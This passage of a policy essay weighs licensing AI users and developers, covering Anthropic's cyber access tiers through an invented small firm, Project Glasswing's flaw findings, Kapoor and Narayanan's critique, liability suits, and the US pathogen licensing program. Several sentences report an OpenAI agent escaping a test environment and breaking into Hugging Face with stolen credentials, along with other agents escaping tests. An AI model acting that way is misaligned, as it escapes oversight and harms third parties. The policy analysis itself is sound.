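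Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request that states a malicious purpose at every tier. Members at every tier must also let it retain their data, unless their organization already has an exemption for its most capable models, known as Mythos-class. For those models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the usual period at 30 days. Anthropic says it retains data because some misuse only shows up across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a question, hoping one gets through. Staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log records each time they do.

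Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion," if it sees activity that violates its policies. Using the access to serve customers without separate approval is one ground for removal. A rejected applicant keeps any lower tier it qualified for and can reapply after seven days.

According to the program's help page from earlier in October, Anthropic might refuse an organization whose main business is not defense, whose identity it cannot confirm, or whose government could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the abilities are more likely to be passed on or repurposed there. An exam could not settle these questions, because they are judgments about where a capability could end up.

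### A small firm applies

A hospital hires Larch Street Security, an invented company with nine employees, to break into its patient portal and report how it got in. One of the testers finds a likely flaw and asks Claude for a working exploit, but the safeguards block the request.

The hospital can't apply instead, because Anthropic wants the firm that does the testing to apply. Larch Street has a Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access, so it also has to set up an account on Claude Console, the service for developers. An administrator then files a single application for the company with its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator shows a passport and may have to take a live selfie.

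The firm must then prove that it does what it claims. An established firm could cite a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Larch Street has neither, so it uses the route for smaller firms. It shows that its business registration is more than a year old, that its website describes its testing services, and that two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security. It also submits a report from a job in the spring, with the client's name blacked out.

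The firm must also attest to its security. Two testers have been using their own laptops, so Larch Street buys company ones. It also runs background checks for the first time. These changes may be the most useful part of the process, because a thief who broke into Larch Street would gain its access to the model.

If Anthropic meets its targets, the firm gets Defense Access within about two days and Red Team Access some weeks later. The administrator sets up a separate workspace for the testers and gives access only to the team named in the application.

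Larch Street still can't use the model on the hospital's portal. Approval covers a company's own systems by default, so the firm has to register its testing as a "managed service," which takes about another week. The firm explains who will operate the model and what clients will receive, and a company officer signs off. The hospital will get a finished report that Larch Street's staff have reviewed, but it may not prompt the model or see its raw answers.

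After perhaps a month, the tester asks for the exploit again and Claude writes it. Anthropic has approved the firm and its service, but not this particular job. It doesn't require a letter from the hospital, so Larch Street remains responsible for having the hospital's permission. A dishonest employee could aim the same tool at a different hospital, and Anthropic would have to catch that through monitoring.

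The process would deter casual criminals and burden large companies very little. It is hardest on capable freelancers, because individuals can't get Red Team Access at all. That restriction may be a sensible precaution, but it also excludes some defenders.

### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. On April 30, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's program began, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa. According to a TechCrunch headline cited in the same newsletter, OpenAI had previously mocked Anthropic for limiting one of its models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that the leading companies were converging on selective access, which lets them control their best hacking models while still selling them. It also gives them influence over which security firms can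 compete.

OpenAI's April restriction applied to a particular model built for security work, while Anthropic's tiers change the safeguards on models it also uses elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is available to the public. Restricting a separate model is simpler, since a customer either has access to it or doesn't. Adjustable safeguards let a company give malware analysts part of the access it gives penetration testers, but the company then depends on automated filters to tell the two kinds of work apart. Anthropic warns approved users that these filters will still sometimes block work their tier allows.

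OpenAI also has an access program in biology, for its model GPT-Rosalind. Approving biologists is harder than approving security testers. A penetration tester works on a system whose owner can consent, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a virus might infect. The approver has to review the project, the laboratory and the institution's biosafety oversight. A mistake could also be harder to repair, because a software company can patch a flaw after an exploit leaks, while protecting people from a virus might take a new vaccine. Success with cyber licenses would therefore be only weak evidence that biology licenses can work.

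Users can be approved for one field without being approved for another. A company with Anthropic's highest tier of cyber access still faces all the usual biology safeguards, much as a pilot's rating for one type of jet doesn't cover another.

### Project Glasswing

Most of the public evidence about what approved users achieve comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on April 7, 2026. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and chose not to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source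 security groups.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. In October it began moving Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier.

The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The software's maintainers have fixed both.

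By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance reports that independent security firms reviewed an early sample of 1,752 findings, judged 90.6% valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical.

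Repairs have been much slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software. In early November the record listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked just 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. It had also marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

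The 217 figure makes the project look worse than it is. KIberblick's German analysis *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Many of the listed findings had also not yet been checked. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October 8 people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source projects.

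But a flaw remains exploitable until someone repairs it, and defenders' head start shrinks in the meantime. When it announced a new program to help defenders, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Approving users gives defenders a capability, but it doesn't supply the people who check reports and write repairs.

Glasswing's results also can't show whether restricting access was worthwhile. The partners would probably have found many of the same flaws if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. The benefit of the restriction is the attacks it prevented in the meantime, and nobody can count those directly.

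### Reaching more defenders

Glasswing has about 200 members, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced cyber capabilities. Giving each of them the same level of review as a Specialized Access applicant would take a very large staff.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to help people without licensing them all. Direct access to the model carries the greatest risk, because a user can steer it toward an attack. A customer who receives only a particular output, such as a suggested repair, has far less opportunity to do that. Anthropic has therefore put Mythos 5 inside a tool that scans a company's own code and proposes repairs, which a person must approve. It is also working with security firms to build the model into their products.

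Under this arrangement the security firm needs approval and its customers don't. A small clinic could benefit from a powerful model through the software it already uses, without submitting identification. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws is useful to an attacker who obtains it. The arrangement also can't replace direct access for penetration testers such as Larch Street, whose work is too varied for a fixed product. But it could reduce the number of people who need a user license to a number that a reviewer could manage.

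### Approvals, refusals and misuse

A screening program can fail by admitting attackers or by turning away defenders. To judge it, an outsider would want to know how many people applied, how many the company refused, how many of the refused applicants had legitimate work, and how many approved users went on to misuse the model. Anthropic's rules for the Cyber Verification Program include none of these figures. In them, Anthropic mentions high demand for Red Team Access but doesn't say how many organizations have it.

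Individual accounts can't fill the gap. Escape, a company that builds automated attack tools for security teams, and the researcher in AppSec Santa have both written approvingly about their admission to Anthropic's program. But applicants who got in quickly have good reason to be pleased, and an impostor who got in would be unlikely to write about it publicly.

The misuse rate matters more as programs grow. If a company approved 200,000 users and one in a thousand intended harm, 200 attackers would face weaker safeguards than the general public does. With 200 users and the same rate, there would probably be no attackers. A low misuse rate among Glasswing's large, well-known partners would be weak evidence about a mass program, where identity fraud and screening errors would be more common. Governments that want to rely on company programs could start by requiring companies to report these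 numbers for each tier.

### Whether a company can issue a license

One objection is that a company program isn't licensing, because it has no legal force. Driving without a license is an offense, but someone Anthropic turns down can lawfully use another model.

When an AI company restricts a dangerous capability to customers it has approved, its approval works like a license. Hospitals do something similar with surgeons, who need a hospital's permission as well as a state license to operate there.

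A company can also enforce its decision in a way that a licensing office usually can't. An unlicensed driver can still start the car, and the police have to catch them afterwards. But if an unapproved user asks Claude for an exploit and the safeguards work, they block the request before any harm happens, without a court or an inspector.

The objection is right that Anthropic's refusal applies only to Anthropic's models, so a rejected applicant can try a competitor or download an open-weight model. No law requires Anthropic to continue its program or its competitors to start one. A company that checks users carefully may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is the same competitive pressure that leads people to propose developer licenses.

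A government could give user checks the legal force they lack by making them a condition of a developer license, or by penalizing any host that skips them, as *The AI Driver's Licence* proposes.

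## The case against licensing either

A license requirement makes everyone wait for permission, including the many developers and users who would never cause harm. Opponents of both kinds of license would rather punish people who cause harm, make companies pay for the damage, and build defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses. Many accept safety standards, audits and duties to report accidents, and object only to having to get official approval first.

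### Kapoor and Narayanan's argument

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in 2023 in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They were writing about developer licenses, which OpenAI had recently asked Congress to create. Their reasoning about enforcement runs roughly like this:

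1. People who want to build a harmful model won't apply for a license, so the government has to find unlicensed training runs.
2. It could make data centers report customers who use a great deal of computing.
3. Training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, and the know-how is already widespread, so the runs worth catching keep getting smaller.
4. The government would therefore need ever more intrusive surveillance and an unprecedented degree of international cooperation.
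5. Even then, licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time."

Their evidence for falling costs came partly from image recognition, where training a system to a fixed level of performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. They also cited Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. They put the cost below $1 million, but the hourly prices they quote give a range of about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, though bulk buyers pay less.

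In the other half of the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that licensing would leave a few companies building all the best models. A security flaw in one model would then become a flaw in thousands of products. If every company used the same hiring model, they could all reject the same applicant. The few licensed developers would also decide what chatbots may discuss, influence their users' opinions, and gain more power over their own regulators. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits to build and test advanced models instead.

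### How the premises have held up

The claim that capabilities spread has held up very well. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months. Kapoor and Narayanan had estimated that restrictions could delay the spread by a few years. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they reduced that estimate to a few months.

Compute thresholds can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and math but almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, so a license tied to that threshold would not have covered it.

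The argument that cheaper training will produce too many developers to police is weaker. Matching last year's abilities gets cheaper, but developing the newest ones gets more expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counted five to ten American firms that could afford it. A new dangerous capability is therefore likely to appear first at a company the regulator already knows, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. This supports licensing developers to delay a capability's spread, but not to contain it forever.

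In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. This is about right for running a copied model, but much less convincing for training a new one, because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the leading-edge chips.

A dispute over the Chinese company Moonshot supports both sides. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July that Moonshot had built its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers, which it reached through Thailand. If he is right, a determined developer got around two sets of controls. But Moonshot needed American chips and access to the American model, so better checks on either might have slowed it down.

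The suspicion that big companies want licensing for their own benefit seemed more plausible in 2023 than it does now. OpenAI later opposed SB 53, a California law much milder than licensing, and asked the state to strengthen it only after OpenAI's models had hacked another company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI could still benefit from licensing despite having opposed SB 53.

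In their newer essay, Kapoor and Narayanan focus less on whether restrictions are feasible and more on where they lead. They worry about measures that act on anticipated harm, burden people who haven't caused it, and bypass normal lawmaking. They expect people to get around any restriction on AI and governments to respond by adding more: first limits on chips, then on open weights, then approval for every release. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. Their precedent is the government's encryption controls, which Daniel Bernstein challenged. The government also opened a criminal investigation of another programmer. After it relaxed the controls, encryption became the basis of online banking.

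They also concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, which is most of what supporters claim for company access programs. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) qualifies the claim that AI is a normal technology with an exception for some future discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

Neither essay contains much about user licenses. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) partly fills that gap by warning that gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and divert money and attention from repairing the systems that attackers exploit.

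### Punishment, liability and defenses

Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime regardless of who wrote the exploit. Criminal law is attractive because it punishes the attacker without restricting the penetration tester. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalized putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. But criminal penalties do little against an attacker whom the police can't reach or who doesn't expect to survive.

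Liability instead puts pressure on the developer. American tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. SB 1047 would have spelled out that duty for frontier developers and let California's attorney general seek damages for disasters that caused mass casualties or cost more than $500 million. SB 53 passed the next year without these provisions. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

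States have sued without waiting for new laws. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists Florida's grounds, including negligence, public nuisance, and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

California's suit against OpenAI concerns dangerous capabilities more directly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices, and take any profits from the risky practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the attorney general calling the attack "entirely foreseeable."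 OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

The suit came almost four months after the disclosure, and a judgment could take much longer. But licensing would not automatically have done better. The agent escaped during testing, before a license to release the model would have applied, and licensing users would not have helped because no user had asked for the attack. Only a license to develop models, with conditions on containing them, could have prevented the attack.

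Kapoor and Narayanan's main alternative to licensing is stronger defenses. They call the goal resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching, but nobody restricted access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders have gained a lot from them because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do.

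The same approach can work in biology. A person with instructions for making a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can therefore track dangerous materials, have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. Disease surveillance, which looks for unusual outbreaks, helps against natural diseases too.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge weaknesses in this plan. Early internet attacks upset the balance between attackers and defenders so badly that 15-year-olds could take down major websites, and schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. They also admit that the US government has invested far too little. Resilience requires money and cooperation from many agencies, which is harder to arrange than an order to one company. Repairs have also fallen far behind the flaws that Project Glasswing finds. More money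 for repairs would help, but this defense is not yet in place.

### Rules for everyone, or rules for the largest companies

The Federal Communications Commission oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Tom Wheeler, who ran it from 2013 to 2017, writes in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that some of them worked badly. Broadcast licenses were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Broadcasters gradually got those obligations weakened or removed but kept the protection from competitors. Licensing also didn't stop pirate stations, one of which was a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expects "pirate AI" too, because anyone can modify a free model.

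Wheeler would keep the safety standards and new federal agency from OpenAI's 2023 proposal but drop the license. The standards would cover everyone who offers AI, not just the largest developers, and would specify acceptable effects rather than designs. Wheeler's example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC required the toy to meet its limits on interference but didn't tell the manufacturer how to build it.

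The toy is a slightly awkward example because the FCC requires device makers to establish compliance before they sell anything, although for many products they can run the tests and declare the result themselves. An AI standard could work that way without becoming a license, because nobody would have to approve the declaration. But self-declaration works much better for radio interference, which a laboratory can measure, than for help with biological weapons.

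Britain tried an approach close to regulating only uses of AI, without creating a new agency. *From Turing to Tomorrow* says the government told existing regulators to oversee AI where people used it, while conceding that these regulators might overlap or contradict each other. As a remedy, the paper proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced developers and separate defenses against misuse of biological design tools.

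Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would regulate the company rather than the model or its use. Their sample rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

One argument for regulating the company instead is that nobody can say precisely what counts as training compute. It is unclear, for example, whether to include the computing that generated artificial training data or a run that failed and had to restart. A company's spending is easier to establish and changes more slowly. Another argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a spy steal a valuable training method, or might own one model that can act independently and a weaker one that knows how to make pathogens. Each model could pass its own test even if the two are dangerous together. Regulators treat banks in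 a similar way because careless management can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are just as critical of regulating uses. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that influenced decisions such as hiring. They thought a small business might need this paperwork just to advertise a job on social media. The bill was far broader than a license for hacking or virology would be, so their criticism of it is only weak evidence against user licenses.

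Regulating the company is not really an alternative to licensing, because it settles whom the rules cover but not what they require. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the requirements open, with options ranging from simple disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants, which includes operating licenses. They also acknowledge that their approach would not cover dangerous models that smaller companies build behind the frontier, and they have no good answer for that case. They write that strict limits on who may use or possess such models might then be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

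### What existing law does without a license

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that rely on disclosure. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report whenever they deploy a new model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the laws, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) covers penalties and timing in Illinois.

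| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| **Yearly independent audit** | No | No | From January 2028 |
| **Filing on ownership with the state** | No | Yes | Yes |

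Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models nationwide. None of the laws requires a developer to wait for approval before releasing a model.

Disclosure gives outsiders something to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). But the law did not cover the Hugging Face hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because the state laws mostly define a serious incident by actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. Scott Wiener, the state senator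 who wrote both SB 53 and the stronger bill before it, called the narrower law a mistake.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document what the models can do and to reduce "systemic risks," such as serious threats to public health or security, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The Next Web reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission might open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month over AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

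### Withdrawing a product and licensing it

The Commission can restrict a model's market access, or even remove the model, but this isn't licensing because the developer doesn't need approval before release. Safe models therefore reach people sooner, and regulators can concentrate on a few worrying cases. But a dangerous model stays on the market until officials notice the danger and act.

Withdrawal also disrupts people who already depend on the product. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, government action took two leading American models offline worldwide for 18 days. A refused license would have disappointed customers but wouldn't have broken anything they had built on the models.

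Voluntary testing can work like licensing in practice. The executive order that President Trump signed that month made pre-release testing voluntary and ruled out reading it as mandatory licensing, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). But a company that expects the government to shut down its model has a strong reason to ask permission before releasing it. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the result an ad hoc licensing regime. Ball used similar words about an earlier stage of the dispute over Mythos in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. That article noted that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a model and no thresholds for doing so. People who oppose licensing because they distrust official discretion should dislike this arrangement even more, since a licensing law would at least have written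 criteria and appeals.

### Harms that can't be undone

Supporters of licensing reply that punishment and liability work only if the harm leaves someone able to pay and someone to compensate. A company that caused a pandemic couldn't pay for it, because the damage would exceed everything the company owns. Its owners would also lose no more in bankruptcy if the damage were a hundred times greater, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

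Defenses can arrive too late. A model gains an ability when its developer finishes training it, while a hospital may take months to patch its software and a new vaccine can take longer. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, they can act before defenses are in place, even if those defenses would eventually have stopped them. IAPS's *After Mythos* argues that limited access, as in Project Glasswing, gives defenders an advantage, provided that government agencies also share threat information quickly. Lawfare warns that later capabilities may be harder to handle than those of Mythos.

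The few months that Kapoor and Narayanan dismiss as too little may be quite valuable if defenders use them, though how valuable depends on the field. In cybersecurity, a few months is enough to patch many important systems. In biology, it might not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine, but the attacker may also need months of laboratory work, during which screening and surveillance could detect an attack in preparation. Kapoor and Narayanan would still object that a temporary restriction tends to become permanent. Lawmakers could partly meet that objection by making a license requirement expire once equally capable open-weight models are available, since after that it would mostly burden people who obey the law.

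## How pathogen research is licensed and what it cost

The United States has licensed work with dangerous pathogens for more than twenty years. Under its Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory needs government approval to keep organisms such as the Ebola virus, and every person who handles them needs a separate clearance. The program is the closest existing equivalent to a government user license for a dangerous dual-use capability, and it has run long enough for researchers to measure, at least roughly, its effect on the science.

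### From mail-order plague to a licensing law

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had studied microbiology and was linked to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. No law prohibited the purchase, but the supplier required customers to run a laboratory, so Harris faxed it a forged letterhead with his home address, and it shipped the vials. When Harris phoned to complain about the delay, his planned experiments worried the staff, who alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015), who co-chaired the committee that proposed the first rules, recounts the case in *Pathogen Security*.

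Congress passed those rules into law in 1996. From April 1997, anyone who shipped or received one of 42 listed agents had to register with the CDC. But a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to register.

That gap mattered in the fall of 2001, when somebody mailed anthrax spores to two senators and several media organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. When the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had anthrax, the CDC could provide only a list that was probably incomplete.

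The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research. It also barred several categories of "restricted persons" from listed agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then turned what had been a rule about shipping into a license, by requiring laboratories to register before possessing or using a listed agent and requiring a government check on each person with access.

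### Licensing the laboratory and the person

The CDC regulates agents that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture regulates those that threaten animals and plants, and both regulate agents such as anthrax that threaten people and animals. The list includes smallpox, plague, foot-and-mouth disease and the toxin ricin. For agents that threaten people, officials consider how badly an agent harms them, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. They review the list at least every two years and last changed it in January 2025. Agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm are classed as "Tier 1" and are subject to extra security rules.

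A university that wants to study plague submits a form naming the agent, the rooms, the work and everyone who will have access. Officials review the form, inspect the site and, if the university meets the rules, issue a certificate for the work described. The university usually has to renew its registration every three years, and it needs approval to add a room or change its research objectives. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) approved 960 such amendments, more than half of them changes to existing objectives, so the program licenses purposes in some detail. A few experiments, such as giving a pathogen resistance to a drug that doctors would use against it, need separate approval.

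The university must also decide that each person has a legitimate need for access. The FBI then runs a "security risk assessment," an electronic search of records for anything that would make the person restricted. Restricted people include those convicted of or indicted for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country unlawfully, and people who have been committed to a mental institution. The government can also refuse anyone a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. A clearance lasts three years.

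The FBI therefore checks the person's past, and the employer confirms that they have a reason for access. A person needs both a position at a registered laboratory and a clean FBI check to get access to plague bacteria.

The sender and the recipient both need authorization before a listed agent is shipped, and the recipient must be registered. Hospitals get an exception because they can't know what is in a patient's blood before they test it. An unregistered hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent must report it and then either register, destroy the sample, or send it to someone who is registered.

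Inspectors may arrive unannounced. If they find serious problems, the program can supervise a plan to correct them, suspend all or part of a registration, revoke it, or refer the laboratory for fines. It reports possible crimes to the FBI.

| Federal Select Agent Program, 2024 | |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions at year's end | 230 |
| People with clearance at year's end | 8,902 |
| Clearances granted or renewed | 4,210 |
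| People refused as restricted | 18 |
| Successful appeals | 0 of 4 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

None of the 273 releases led to illness. A release can be a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet, and 190 of the reports came from unregistered laboratories, where staff may handle a sample before anyone knows what it contains. The laboratory recovered the material in one of the nine losses, and the program attributed the other eight to record-keeping problems.

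The FBI flagged about one person for every 230 clearances. This low refusal rate could mean that the check deters bad applicants or that there were hardly any to deter. Seven of the 18 people flagged were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions and three used illegal drugs. These are reasonable grounds for caution around anthrax, but they are weak evidence of whether someone wants to use it as a weapon.

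The absence of reported thefts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because laboratories can report only what they notice. In 2014 a scientist at the National Institutes of Health came across decades-old vials of smallpox. The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* cites that discovery in covering a Government Accountability Office audit, which found flaws in approved laboratories' safety measures and a lack of independent oversight. The auditors concluded that the program did not meet their key elements of effective oversight.

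### The authorized researcher

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) blames the 2001 anthrax letters on Bruce Ivins, who had spent more than 20 years working on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Investigators traced the spores genetically to a flask he had created and maintained. They found that he had been alone in the laboratory late at night shortly before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and that he couldn't convincingly explain why. They also ruled out everyone else with access to the flask.

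Ivins died from an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case against him never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Before Ivins, the FBI had pursued Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same laboratory. That investigation was public by August 2002, and the FBI later cleared him.

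If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, the deadliest misuse of a listed agent in the United States came from someone whose job gave him good reason to have it. Congress created the FBI's security risk assessments only afterwards, but they might well have cleared him. They search for convictions and psychiatric commitments, and don't cover what someone writes to a friend or says to a psychiatrist. The department describes e-mails about Ivins's struggle with serious psychological problems, and a therapist's court filing that mentions homicidal threats going back to graduate school.

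The changes that followed targeted insiders. The Defense Department issued a security directive for its laboratories, and the Army built its own program to vet staff and track agents. In 2010 President Obama ordered the creation of Tier 1, and a federal panel chose 13 agents for it. Laboratories that hold these agents must now assess whether people are suitable before granting them access, and keep assessing them afterwards. They must also brief staff every year on how to spot and report suspicious behavior. Only people with specific approval may enter outside normal working hours, a rule that addresses the kind of access Ivins had when he spent nights alone with the flask.

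These measures rely on colleagues to notice things that no database contains. They also risk casting suspicion on people who are merely odd or unpopular, and Hatfill's experience shows how far suspicion can go before the evidence clears someone.

### Counting the cost in papers

Dias and colleagues published the best-known attempt to measure the program's effect on research, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, leaving out papers the rules wouldn't affect, such as review articles, and compared the counts with research funding. Their comparison organism was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often causes infections in hospitals but isn't on the list. Morse reports the results, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

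| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unlisted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the comparison group, also became more expensive, although it faced no new security rules. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola research would otherwise have risen at the same rate, the additional increase was about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

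Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for research on both listed organisms rose after 2001, and when a field suddenly receives a lot of money, some of it goes to buildings and training before any papers are published. Morse adds that the study didn't account for the kind of research being done, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal experiments under high containment. The study also covered only two organisms from a list of more than 60.

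The same study also found that the total number of papers on the two organisms rose markedly, though The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* emphasized the fall in papers per dollar. More institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, though many didn't stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In interviews, most scientists perceived more collaboration than before but complained that shipping samples and getting people into laboratories had become slow and tedious. So the laws did not stop the research, but they may have made each result considerably more expensive at a time when the government was willing to pay.

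Later work has done little to narrow the estimate. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed scientists, laboratory officials and companies about the rules in force after Tier 1. They found that many institutions had limited the number of people in their select agent programs and cut back on visiting scientists to save on personnel checks. Slow vetting delayed hiring. Some researchers moved to unregulated topics, and some institutions gave up select agent work. The team interviewed too few people to tell how common these effects were, and did not try to quantify them because hardly any data existed.

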